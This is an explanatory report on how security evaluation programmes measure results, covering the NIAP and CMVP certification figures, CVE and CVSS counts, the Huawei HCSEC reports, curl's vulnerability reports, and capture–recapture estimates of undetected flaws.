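# Outcome metrics for security evaluation programmes: what counts of findings and fixes show

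## What security testing programmes do and what they count

Security testing means looking for weaknesses in a product or system before an attacker uses them. Developers test their own work, but many also pay outsiders to test it, and some buyers, including governments, require outside testing. An evaluation programme is a standing arrangement in which people outside the development team test products or systems for security or safety. Governments have run such programmes for decades. Large software companies later set up their own, and since 2023 several governments have created institutes that test AI models.

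Most of these programmes report their work as counts of problems reported, flaws confirmed and repairs shipped. These counts are easy to collect because the work itself produces them. The people who fund a programme, however, usually want attackers to succeed less often and do less damage. Repairs lead to that result only through several intermediate steps, any of which can fail.

### Five kinds of programme

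Product certification is the most formal kind of programme. In the US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a vendor picks an accredited commercial laboratory and pays it a negotiated price. The laboratory tests the product against a written set of security claims, and NIAP checks the results and issues a certificate. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the public sees the list of certified products and a summary report, while the laboratory's detailed findings stay under nondisclosure agreements. A certificate means that the product met its stated claims, not that it is secure. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025), by NIAP's director, gives a figure of more than 250 products. Vendors have a commercial reason to take part, since they can often pay for one evaluation and sell in many countries. According to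 a NIAP brochure for vendors (2023), 31 nations recognise evaluations under the Common Criteria, the international standard behind the scheme.

In a penetration test, the owner of a system pays specialists to try to break into it, after both sides have agreed what the testers may touch. In an example from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a customer offers $100,000 for tests of one hundred internet addresses. The payment is for testing the addresses, so the price is the same whether the testers find fifty problems or none. Besides finding vulnerabilities, such work can check that a system complies with a policy, as Souppaya and Scarfone note in a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The testers give their report to the customer, who seldom publishes it.

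A red team imitates a particular kind of attacker and works towards a goal, such as reading the payroll database, often without the defenders' knowledge. It needs only one way in, so it can do its job well and still report very few flaws. AI developers also use the term for people who try to make a model misbehave.

In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its products and pays only for the reports it accepts. Bounties are usually open to anyone who follows the rules, though some are by invitation. Testers usually earn nothing for reporting a flaw that someone else has already reported. Many companies hire a platform to receive and sort the reports. The company sees every report and largely decides what the public sees.

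Large automated searches replace most of the testers with computing power. The older technique is fuzzing, in which software feeds a program millions of malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. Google has run a fuzzing service for open-source projects since 2016 and pays for the machines. The service sends its reports first to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and the details become public later. More recently, AI developers have used language models to search source code for weaknesses. With both techniques, whoever pays for the search often does not have to make the repairs.

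Government AI evaluation institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart within NIST, are the newest kind of security testing programme. Taxpayers fund them. Their staff and contractors test models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. They often test models before release, with access that the developer grants voluntarily. The developer receives the detailed results, of which the public sees only a selection. An extra uncertainty in these tests is their predictive validity, or how well the results forecast what happens in real use.

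In all five arrangements, testers normally don't see what happens after they submit their report. Somebody else would have to observe whether users ever run the repaired version and what attackers do next.

### Findings, flaws and records

A finding is anything a tester reports as a possible problem, before anyone has confirmed it. For example, a scanner might flag a web server because its version number is an old one with a known weakness. An engineer then finds that the supplier has already repaired the weakness without changing the number. The report is still a finding, even though the server does not have the weakness. If the engineer confirms that the weakness is real, the finding is called a flaw.

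A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. Other flaws, such as a mistake in a manual, don't affect security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to the detriment of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that an attacker can read something, alter it or put it out of action. The rules advise against treating behaviour with no security effect as a vulnerability, but leave many less clear cases, such as insecure default settings, to judgement.

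A fix is a change that removes a flaw or blocks its use. It counts as installed only once users run it. A website fix is installed almost as soon as it is written, because the company that writes it also runs the server. A fix for a phone, a router or a hospital scanner can take months or years to be installed.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a CVE record, contains the descriptive data about a vulnerability associated with an identifier (CVE Program, 2020). Organisations authorised by the programme assign the identifiers and publish the records. Many of these organisations supply the products concerned. Every record must name at least one product that the vulnerability affects or may affect, and give the vulnerability's type or cause if the publisher knows it.

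The basic unit of a CVE record is a vulnerability that a developer can fix independently of others, so twenty products that are vulnerable because they share one faulty library share one record. Under the rules, publishers should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, even if the maker has stopped issuing fixes for the product, so a count of records does not show how many vulnerabilities were fixed. The count also excludes vulnerabilities that nobody makes public, which normally include those that a certification laboratory catches before a product ships.

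Many reports sort flaws by severity score, usually using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current version, a score of 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or above is "critical". *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". This is because NVD's analysts score the innate characteristics of a vulnerability, not whether attackers are currently using it or how much the affected system matters to the organisation that owns it. When a supplier announces a vulnerability without giving details, NVD's stated practice is to assume the worst and assign a 10.0, so a top score can reflect missing details.

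Until recently, NIST gave its own severity score to every vulnerability in the catalogue. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its analysts could not keep up, even though they processed a record number in 2025, nearly 42,000. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 they would add details only to records that meet certain priorities, and would no longer routinely score records that the submitting organisation had already scored. A programme that reports how many "critical" flaws it found may therefore be relying on a score from the product's own supplier, without an independent score to compare it with.

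### From a test to less harm

Between a test and a safer public lie seven links, counting the test itself.

| Link | What someone can count | Who has to act | Output or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Products tested, hours spent | Tester | Output |
| Finding | Reports received | Tester | Output |
| Confirmed flaw | Reports that hold up | Developer or reviewer | Output |
| Fix | Repairs released | Developer | Output |
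| Installed fix | Share of devices running the repair | Users | Early outcome |
| Fewer successful attacks | Break-ins per month | Attackers, by failing or giving up | Outcome |
| Less harm | Money lost, services interrupted, people hurt | Nobody in particular | Outcome |

An output is what a programme produces, such as reports and fixes, and an outcome is what then changes in the world. The line between them is somewhat arbitrary at the fifth link. A hospital that updates its own scanners could reasonably call the updates its output, but for the programme that found the flaw they are an outcome, because the hospital may decline to install them. The fourth link is also debatable, because in most programmes the tester cannot write the fix and can only press for it.

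Impact is the part of an outcome that the programme caused. The word asks for a comparison with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme:

impact = harm without the programme − harm with the programme

Both terms cover the same users over the same period. Anyone with decent records can estimate the second term. The first is what would have happened without the programme, which nobody can observe, so an evaluator has to infer it from evidence such as similar products that nobody tested. A comparison with the previous year is a poor substitute, because attackers change their methods and targets, and products gain and lose users. The figures would therefore have changed even without the programme.

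The counterfactual also matters at the earlier links. If the developer's own staff would have found the same flaw a month later, the programme only brought the repair forward by a month, but it will still count the flaw in full in its report.

### How NIST's guide sorts measures

NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, December 2024), which replaced a 2008 edition, provides the nearest thing to an official vocabulary. The guide is written for organisations that protect their own systems, so it needs some adjustment to apply to a testing programme. It divides measures into four types.

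Implementation measures track the progress of particular controls (safeguards or countermeasures). According to the guide, they cover quantitative outputs, such as the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches. Effectiveness measures assess whether the controls work and bring about the desired outcomes. The guide's example is a five-year chart of the share of security incidents caused by badly configured access controls. Efficiency measures concern speed, such as how fast an organisation responds to an incident. Impact measures cover the effect on the organisation's mission, including costs, fines and public trust.

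In this classification, counts of findings and fixes are implementation measures, the time from report to repair is an efficiency measure, and a fall in successful attacks is an effectiveness measure. Under the guide, organisations start with implementation measures and never drop them entirely, but they should broaden their effort to the other three types once the controls are in place.

NIST uses "impact" in a different sense from the one defined above. Its guide gives the share of an organisation's budget that goes to security controls as a general example of an impact measure, and elsewhere gives the known costs of breaches at similar firms. Neither figure involves a comparison with what would have happened without the programme. The guide also lists the cost savings that a security programme produces, which do require an estimate of what the organisation would otherwise have spent or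 lost. A programme could therefore follow the guide and report an "impact measure" in good faith without assessing what the programme caused.

The guide is fairly sceptical of raw counts. Schroeder and colleagues observe that the average time to repair a vulnerability measures patching efficiency more precisely than the number patched in a year. They also class the number of known vulnerabilities among the measures that can mislead, because it depends heavily on the quality of the work behind it, but they do not advise dropping such numbers. In another of their examples, an organisation that cares above all about keeping its public website available could accurately measure the average number of port scans per day (automated probes for open connections), but the figure would have no bearing on its goal.

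### One flaw, followed to the end

In an invented example, a company sells a home router, and 100,000 of them are in use. Criminals take over about 500 a month by trying the factory password, which many owners never change. In March a bounty hunter reports that a crafted web request lets anyone on the internet skip the login page. The company's engineers confirm the flaw by reproducing it. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity and receives a CVE record, and the company pays the hunter well. In May the company releases new software that fixes the flaw.

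The bounty programme can now report success at three links in its annual report: a valid finding, a confirmed critical flaw and a shipped fix. By December, 20,000 owners have installed the new software. But the criminals have never been interested in the login trick, because guessing passwords works and is free. They still take 500 routers a month, the same number as before the fix, so the harm to owners has not changed.

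It helps to write the chain as a rough product. The harm that one finding averts is approximately

c × f × u × a × n × h

where

- c is the probability that the finding is a real flaw;
- f is the probability that the developer then fixes it;
- u is the share of devices that run the fix;
- a is the number of attacks that would have succeeded through the flaw if nobody had fixed it;
- n is the share of those attacks for which the attacker had no other way in;
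- h is the average harm per attack.

The model assumes that owners who update are as likely to be targets as owners who do not, which is doubtful. It also ignores the chance that news of a fix alerts attackers to the flaw. For the router, c and f are both 1, u is 0.2 and a is 0, so the product is 0. Counts of findings, flaws and fixes provide information about c and f but not about the other four factors.

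The same counts can also appear when a bounty prevents many break-ins. In another version of the example, the routers update themselves, so nearly all of them run the fix by June, and a second gang works out the login trick in July. This gang has no other way in, and without the fix it would have broken into 400 more routers a month. The annual report still lists one finding, one critical flaw and one fix, and there are still about 500 break-ins a month. But the bounty has prevented roughly 400 more each month, provided that the company's own engineers would not have found and closed the hole before July anyway.

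## What the NIAP and CMVP certification schemes reported

In March 2006 GAO recommended that the US product certification scheme, NIAP, consider documenting its effectiveness with counts of findings, flaws and fixes. The Defense Department agreed, but NIAP did not carry out the recommendation. NIST's separate scheme for encryption products collected such counts and published some of them.

### How a US evaluation worked

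NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, formed NIAP in 1997 to raise confidence in commercial security products. By 2006 the NSA was doing all the validation work. From July 2002, federal policy required agencies, with some exceptions, to buy evaluated products for national security systems, which hold classified information or support intelligence work. Vendors who wanted to sell to this market needed a certificate from NIAP or a recognised equivalent.

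An evaluation began with the security target, a document in which the vendor described the product's security functions and its intended operating environment. The laboratory examined only what this document covered. Vendors could base it on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, but the scheme did not require this.

The vendor also chose an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which describes how much analysis and testing the product received. A higher level does not by itself mean a more secure product. *Under attack*, a 2007 press report from Route Fifty, lists 186 validated products, 181 of them at level 4 or below. At those levels the scheme required no automated review of the source code, as Larsen, Burton and colleagues noted in *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (2006), an Institute for Defense Analyses study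 for the US government.

The vendor prepared the documentation, which took about six months on average, and the laboratory then checked it and tested the product. If the product did not match its security target, the vendor could change either the product or the claims, and the evaluation continued. NIAP's validators reviewed the results as the laboratory completed them. In 2004 NIAP's director, Jean Schaffer, put the cost at $100,000 to $170,000 for level 2 and $300,000 to $750,000 for level 4, where an evaluation took one to two years. Her figures come from a news story about her conference talk, quoted in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Common Criteria*.

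### GAO's recommendation and what became of it

GAO found that NIAP had no measures of its own effectiveness and had not collected or analysed data on the findings, flaws and fixes from its evaluations. Officials said the laboratories held this information, but that their nondisclosure agreements with vendors made it difficult to collect. GAO accepted that the agreements protect trade secrets, but suggested that laboratories could release summary figures without breaching them.

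GAO also surveyed 24 federal agencies. Of the 18 that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit. Eleven said a list of evaluated products helped them decide what to buy, nine said they got thorough and accurate documentation, and one mentioned greater standardisation. None of these benefits was a drop in successful attacks, and GAO did not verify the answers.

The recommendation was to consider collecting and reporting measures of effectiveness, which could include summary information on the number of "findings, flaws, and associated fixes". In its reply, the Defense Department said that NIAP had already begun collecting such measures. NIAP had gathered its figures for 2004 and 2005 to provide general statistics for presentations, mostly through informal queries to the laboratories. It was now taking more detailed figures from monthly status reports and drafting a template for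 a report at the end of each evaluation, which would list every change to the product, its user documentation and the vendor's processes. The department described the goal as demonstrating that evaluations provide value. A programme with that goal, rather than the goal of finding out whether they do, has little reason to dwell on evaluations that changed nothing.

GAO later closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented". In 2007 the department had explained that NIAP's budget was tight and that its staff had concentrated on redesigning how they oversaw evaluations and on setting up fees to recover the cost of validation from vendors. Because of these changes, NIAP had to completely revise its plan for gathering data.

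If NIAP had produced the counts, they would have covered only the steps from finding a problem to fixing it, but they could have shown whether some laboratories rarely found any problems.

Two months before GAO's report, Larsen and colleagues had also tried to gather data on NIAP's costs and benefits, but could not find enough for a business case. They attributed this to the difficulty of obtaining such data and connecting it to results, and warned against treating the shortage as a verdict on the scheme. Without outcome data, they relied mainly on policy documents, a look at NIAP's processes, and more than 750 comments from stakeholders to conclude that NIAP provided "a useful and significant service". Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, also lacked outcome data but took the opposite view in Route Fifty's report. He thought the evidence so far pointed to a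 waste of time and resources, and complained that the scheme had no feedback loop for measuring and refining its process.

### Two sets of figures for one scheme

Schaffer said in 2004 that NIAP had approved every product it had evaluated, and that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of the products and led vendors to add or extend security features in about 40%. Two years later, NIAP officials told GAO that evaluations found software flaws in nearly all products and led to two or three fixes each on average.

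The figures differ a lot, but both could be accurate, because Schaffer counted products with exploitable flaws, while the officials in 2006 referred to software flaws of any kind. Some of the fixes may also have been corrections to manuals. One laboratory told GAO that all 90 products it had evaluated had documentation flaws, and the four vendors that GAO asked about flaws spoke of problems in "their products or their product documentation".

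NIAP had evaluated 127 products by February 2006. If each product received two to three fixes, the total would be roughly 250 to 380 fixes. At Schaffer's rate, only about 38 of the products would have had an exploitable flaw removed. A reader who saw only the number of fixes would probably think much more highly of the scheme.

The remaining 70% of products in Schaffer's figures are also hard to interpret, because some may have had no exploitable flaws and the laboratory may have missed the flaws in others. The 100% approval rate is even less informative. Shostack + Friends Blog pointed out that a vendor could keep coming back until its product passed, and that the public would see only the final report. If NIAP counted only completed evaluations, vendors who gave up would not lower the rate either.

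### Flaws that leave the evaluation without a fix

According to GAO, when the laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing the flaw. Vendors had to fix only the flaws in the features that remained.

Suppose that a laboratory tests a firewall and finds two flaws in its logging and three in its remote administration. The vendor fixes the two logging flaws, deletes remote administration from the security target, and receives a certificate. The product still ships with remote administration. An annual report could describe this evaluation in at least two ways:

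| When someone counts the flaws | Flaws | Fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the laboratory finds them | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| At the end, within the final boundary | 2 | 2 | 100% |

A competitor who fixes all five flaws also scores 100% on the second method, as does every certified product, because the scheme's rules require it. A customer who uses remote administration on the first firewall is exposed to three flaws that the vendor and the laboratory know about. The vendor may repair them later, but no count from the evaluation would include those repairs.

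The option to reduce the claims probably also affects which flaws vendors fix. Larsen and colleagues reported that reducing the claims was usually an easier way to obtain a certificate than changing the product, although nobody had gathered enough data to say how often vendors did so. If vendors fix the easy flaws and drop from their claims the features with flaws that are hard to fix, the count of fixes will overstate how much the evaluation improved the product. NIAP was working to have changes to the claims documented, but only sophisticated customers would read the documents. If a buyer required conformance to a protection profile, the vendor could not reduce the claims below what the profile required.

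Similar cases exist in other countries that use the Common Criteria. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of certificates worldwide, describes a network camera certified under Norway's scheme. The evaluation treated the camera's network interface as always trusted, on the grounds that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". The laboratory therefore probably did not test the interface, which an attacker on the network would reach first.

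NIAP has since tightened its rules. In *SoK*, Patel (2026), who worked as an evaluator at a NIAP-accredited laboratory from 2019 to 2021, explains that the US scheme has dropped assurance levels and now requires every product in a category to match the same protection profile exactly. A vendor can no longer delete a mandatory function that turns out to be flawed. However, profiles leave some choices to the vendor, and a security target can assign a function such as authentication to another system. The laboratory then assumes that the function works.

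Vendors also still change their claims during testing. In Patel's example, a security target lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods), the evaluator finds only nine in operation, and the vendor amends the document. This resolves the finding but leaves the product unchanged, so it is not a fix in the sense used here. NIAP's planned reports of 2006 would have listed corrections to important user documentation alongside changes to the product, so a total drawn from them could have mixed the two.

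### NIST's figures for encryption products

NIST runs the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) jointly with Canada's Communications Security Establishment. A cryptographic module is hardware or software that performs encryption, either as a product in itself, such as a smart card, or as a component of other products. Accredited commercial laboratories test modules against a federal standard, FIPS 140, and US federal agencies must use modules that have passed. Before those tests, a related programme, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP), checks that the module's code carries out each encryption algorithm as its published specification says.

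Unlike NIAP, these programmes had counts to report. By 2011 NIST was collecting quarterly statistics from every testing laboratory. Both schemes used commercial laboratories accredited by the same NIST programme. Confidentiality therefore did not rule out summary figures in this kind of work, though the contracts may have differed.

The early figures come from a 2002 talk by the CMVP's director, Annabelle Lee, which Route Fifty reported in *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT*. The later figures come from two 2011 NIST handouts, *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* and *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*.

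| Share with security flaws | 2002 | Around 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 80 of 164 (49%) | 61% |
| Algorithm implementations | 88 of 332 (27%) | 8% |

Lee reported documentation errors separately, which avoids one of the problems with NIAP's figures. The security flaws in modules involved physical protection, random number generation, and key management.

Over about nine years, the share of flawed modules rose and the share of flawed algorithm implementations fell. In the two handouts, NIST concluded from both figures that the programme "has stimulated improved quality and security assurance". A high share means that the laboratories caught many flaws before sale, and a low share could mean that vendors had learned to avoid them. But if NIST can count either a rise or a fall as a success, neither is evidence that the programme worked.

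The rise for modules does not show that they became less secure either. The share that a laboratory reports is roughly a product of two numbers:

share with flaws found = share with flaws × chance that the laboratory finds one

Suppose that in 2002 90% of modules had flaws and laboratories detected flaws in 54% of those modules. The reported share would be 49%. If by 2011 only 70% had flaws but laboratories detected flaws in 87% of those, the reported share would be 61%. The published figure would have risen even though the modules had improved, because the laboratories had become better at detecting flaws. With other values, the same rise could occur because the modules had got worse.

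The modules and their makers had also changed. FIPS 140-2 replaced the previous version of the standard in 2001, and from May 2002 laboratories could test only against the new version. Validated products came from 60 companies in 2002 and from more than 350 by 2011, and many of those companies would have been new to the process. Changes in testing effort and in the definition of a flaw can also affect the figure.

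The fall for algorithms more likely reflects a real improvement. These tests compare the code with a fixed specification, so the laboratories are unlikely to have become much worse at spotting errors. Vendors probably did submit code with fewer errors, but it may not have been newly written. Patel notes that a validation earned on one processor may not cover a product that uses another. A vendor who moves a proven library to new hardware may therefore need to validate it again, which adds another clean result to the total. The total grew from the 332 implementations in Lee's figures to more than 8,700 validations in 2011, and the percentage does not show how many of these were repeats.

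### The "less than a 50 percent chance" claim

The CMVP handout goes beyond the count. It claims that without the programme, federal buyers would have had "less than a 50 percent chance" of getting a module that worked correctly. This is a statement about the counterfactual, and it seems to come from subtracting 61% from 100%, which leaves 39%. The subtraction gives the right answer only under several assumptions:

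- The modules that vendors brought to the laboratories were like the ones that agencies would otherwise have bought. A vendor who expects the laboratory to catch mistakes may submit a less finished module.
- Agencies would have bought sound and flawed modules in proportion to their numbers. The handout itself mentions that a single module may be part of several products, so a few popular modules could largely determine the real odds.
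- Without the programme, no vendor would have corrected a flaw before the sale, and no agency would have tested for it.
- Every flaw in the count made the cryptography incorrect in a way that mattered to the buyer.
- The laboratories found every flawed module. If they missed some, the chance of buying a correct one was even lower than 39%, so an error here would strengthen the claim.

The third assumption is the least plausible, because vendors had customers and reputations to lose. Even a small departure from it would overturn the claim. If vendors had corrected 18% of the flawed modules without the programme, the share still flawed at the point of sale would have been 0.61 × 0.82, or 50%. If they had corrected more, a buyer would have had a better than even chance of getting a correct module.

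The same subtraction for algorithms gives a 92% chance of a correct implementation. The CAVP handout does not mention this number and claims only that without the programme, the government "would not know" whether it was buying correctly implemented cryptography. That claim is easier to defend because it concerns what buyers know and does not depend on what vendors would have done without the programme.

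### What came to light after certification

Another way to judge a certification scheme is to look for flaws in the products it has passed. Janovsky and colleagues did this with software called sec-certs, which collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates from all countries. It compared each product's maker, name and version with the entries in the National Vulnerability Database. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

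The researchers found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7% of the total. This figure is almost certainly too low. Only 684 certificates, or 13%, matched any product entry in the database, so the software could not find vulnerabilities for most products. Smart card makers in particular seldom use CVE records to report flaws. However, the researchers also counted vulnerabilities in parts of a product outside the boundary of the evaluation, which a laboratory can't fairly be blamed for missing because it was never asked to examine those parts.

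About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date, and 41% before it. Vendors may have patched the certified versions without saying so publicly, so the products in the second group were not necessarily certified with known vulnerabilities. But at least one vendor issued an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before certification. Several other updates dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasoning only in an unpublished report.

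The study also contains some evidence in favour of certification. Products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average, with a rank correlation of −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The number of vulnerabilities hardly varied with the level (−0.02). The researchers suggest that more thorough evaluation may prevent the worst flaws. But vendors tend to seek high levels for particular kinds of product, whose vulnerabilities may differ in severity for other reasons. The comparison also leaves out uncertified products.

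Some of the most serious cases involve security chips, which are among the most heavily evaluated products. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how a software library for Infineon's chips generated RSA keys, a common type of encryption key. The flaw could let an attacker recover a private key. Estonia's national identity cards contained one of the affected chips. A memo to EU members in June 2017 named two other certified products, and the Estonian government received the information it needed only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

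The number of evaluations that missed ROCA is hard to establish. Its discoverers did not report how many certificates were affected. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the CVE record and found 119 more that refer to those 16, while a text search for the library's version number returns 32. The 119 are only candidates, because a certificate can mention another without its product containing the faulty part. Even where a card does contain the chip, its evaluators may have relied on the chip's certificate instead of testing the key generation again, so a count of affected certificates would not show how many times a laboratory looked for the flaw and failed to find it.

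*TPM-FAIL* (2019) describes an attack that recovered signing keys from an STMicroelectronics chip certified under both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2. The attack worked by measuring how long the chip took to produce signatures. NIST's algorithm tests would not catch a flaw like this, because the signatures are mathematically correct and only the timing reveals the key. The 8% figure for flawed algorithm implementations therefore does not cover flaws of this kind.

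A later flaw, EUCLEAK, also lets an attacker extract the secret key for digital signatures by observing a device while it works. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security apparently had the flaw. They had to be recertified because they met the security criteria only with updated software.

An escape rate is the share of all known flaws that testing missed. Calculating it for these schemes requires the number of flaws the laboratories caught and the number found later, but the public records still contain only part of this information. According to Patel, the security targets and certification reports for Common Criteria products are public, but the laboratories' technical reports are still unpublished. For NIST's modules, the charts in sec-certs' *FIPS 140* show how many received certificates each year, of what type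 and at what security level, and how many months modules spent waiting, but they don't count flaws or fixes.

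## What makes a count of findings go up or down

NIST's figures for encryption modules showed a rising share with flaws, which could mean worse modules or better laboratories. Any count of findings has the same ambiguity. A rough model separates the possible causes:

expected count = N × d × k

where

- N is the number of flaws in whatever the testers may examine;
- d is the average chance that the testers detect any one of them;
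- k is the number of entries that each detected flaw adds to the count.

If a programme counts every detected flaw once, k is 1. k is higher if two people can report the same flaw and both reports count, and lower if the programme excludes flaws below a set severity. A count of raw findings also includes false alarms, which are not in the formula. Only N reflects how secure the product is, and nobody observes N directly.

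### Causes of change other than security

Suppose a tester has a 2% chance of finding any given flaw on each day of testing. After t days, the chance d that the tester has found a given flaw is 1 − 0.98^t. In a product with 100 flaws, ten days of testing would find about 18 and forty days about 55. The count triples although the product is the same. Dividing by the number of days doesn't fully correct for this, because the average falls from 1.8 flaws a day to 1.4 as fewer flaws remain to be found.

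An extreme case is curl, an open-source program for transferring data, whose maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because they needed a rest. Its count fell to almost nothing for reasons unrelated to its code. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, recalls in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that one report reached him by private email and he ignored it. He also belongs to other security teams that stayed open, and they received reports at nearly the same rate as before. He expected that people might have saved up their curl reports for August, in which case a monthly chart would show a dip and then a jump.

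Better skills and tools raise d. In 2026 curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in a single release, a record at the time. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, people found them in a community effort after Anthropic's AI model Mythos found a bug in curl. One of the 18 had been in the code for 25 years, so it had been part of N all that time, and only the chance of detecting it had changed.

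Widening a programme's scope, such as by adding a second product, raises the count of findings without making any product less secure. The count also depends on how the tester treats duplicates. If a maker ships five versions of the same base station and all five share a flaw, the tester can count it once or five times.

The severity threshold can matter more than any of these. In November 2026 curl received its first report from a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how the maintainers sorted the results, and his figures give at least five possible counts for the same batch:

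| What someone counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Everything in the scanner's report | 68 |
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 45 |
| Claimed vulnerabilities that pointed to a real problem of some kind | 41 |
| Vulnerabilities that curl confirmed | 5 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities of medium severity or above | 0 |

Of the 41 problems, the maintainers classed 5 as vulnerabilities and 36 as "just a bug". They had recently tightened their criteria for rating a report as even low severity, so some of the 36 would probably have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Four other findings pointed to no real problem, and one of them recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

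### Worse products or better testing: the Huawei reports

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) tests equipment that the Chinese company Huawei supplies to British telephone and internet operators. Huawei owns HCSEC. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) audits HCSEC's technical work, and a board with members from government, the operators and Huawei reports on HCSEC each year.

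In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board noted that the number of vulnerabilities and issues reported to operators had risen to "several hundred" in 2018. The board considered this "broadly in line with previous years" because the centre had completed 39 product evaluations that year, up from 27 in 2017. This simple correction for effort and scope works if the products were about the same size in both years and the testers spent about as long on each.

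In 2019 the centre completed 42 product evaluations, only 8% more than the year before, yet the number of vulnerabilities and issues rose "significantly", so the extra evaluations could not explain the increase. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, NCSC attributes the growth to "HCSEC's increasing effectiveness and the analysis of some specific, poorly written components". It "does not view the increase in vulnerabilities as an indicator of a further decline" in the quality of Huawei's products, but says the increase certainly doesn't indicate any marked improvement either.

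NCSC's explanation has two parts. The first is that the centre became more effective, which means a higher d, and it had improved its scanning tools. The second is that the testers examined poorly written components, and a team that spends its time on the worst code will find more flaws than one that samples evenly. Both are plausible, but outsiders can't check them because the board described the trend in words and did not publish the number of flaws per evaluation. NCSC also had some stake in the first part, because it was responsible for judging whether the centre did its job well.

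Elsewhere in the 2020 report, NCSC calls the "increasing number and severity of vulnerabilities" a particular concern, although it also found that their character had not changed significantly. The two statements about numbers are compatible if the concern is how many serious flaws the operators have to manage, rather than whether Huawei's new code is worse than its old code. The two statements about severity are harder to reconcile.

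In 2020 the pandemic kept staff out of the secure building, and the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported only 24 product evaluations. If the number of flaws per evaluation had stayed constant, the drop in evaluations alone would have cut the count by 43%. The centre had also planned to fully introduce a new process that year that spent less time on low-impact issues. A fall in the count would therefore have been poor evidence that products had improved, and the board still concluded that there had been "no overall improvement".

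In each of these years, NCSC based its verdict on Huawei more on evidence about how the company wrote software than on the count of findings, which had little influence. For example, Huawei's programmers broke the company's own secure coding rules, and when Huawei fixed a set of critical vulnerabilities in 2019, it introduced another major problem into the same product.

### The growth of CVE records in 2026

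The largest recent change in a count of findings is in the public CVE catalogue. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts the high- and critical-severity records from 21 well-known sources, such as Microsoft, Google and the Linux project, and excludes other sources to avoid noisy submissions. Before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the highest monthly total was about 490. It reached around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July, roughly five times the earlier peak.

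Software from these organisations is very unlikely to have gained five times as many serious flaws in three months, so much of the growth must come from d. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that some of the growth occurred because flaws have become easier to find. The announcement also made more people interested in looking for them. Better tools and greater effort both raise d, and the monthly totals do not separate their effects.

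Counts also change when people revise severity scores. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI put the June total at more than 3.5 times the previous high, which was then about 440. As people revised the severity scores of records from 2025, that high rose to about 490, and the multiple for June fell to a little over 3. The multiple could fall this way without any change in June's total. Totals for the most recent months may also change as their scores are revised.

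Many more records may be coming. Anthropic claims that Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in critical software, has found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. If the finders publish them gradually, the monthly count could stay high long after discoveries slow down.

Since each record normally represents a real vulnerability, the rise shows that these products contained many more serious flaws than the catalogue had listed. It doesn't show whether users are now safer. Fixes reduce the number of remaining flaws, but attackers can use similar tools, so their chance of finding each one that remains has probably gone up too.

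### Estimating what the testers missed

When two testers examine the same product separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate N, the total number of vulnerabilities in the product. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that tester A finds 40 flaws and tester B finds 30, and that 12 of these are the same. A found 12 of B's 30 flaws, or 40%. If B's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, A found about 40% of the total, so the total is about 40 / 0.4 = 100. In general:

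estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / shared flaws = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the testers know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, so an estimated 42 remain. The estimate requires several assumptions:

- Both testers examine the same version, and nobody adds or removes flaws between the two tests.
- The testers work independently, without sharing leads.
- Someone can tell reliably when two reports describe the same flaw.
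- Flaws do not differ much in how easy they are to find, or at least the flaws that are easy for A are not also the ones that are easy for B.

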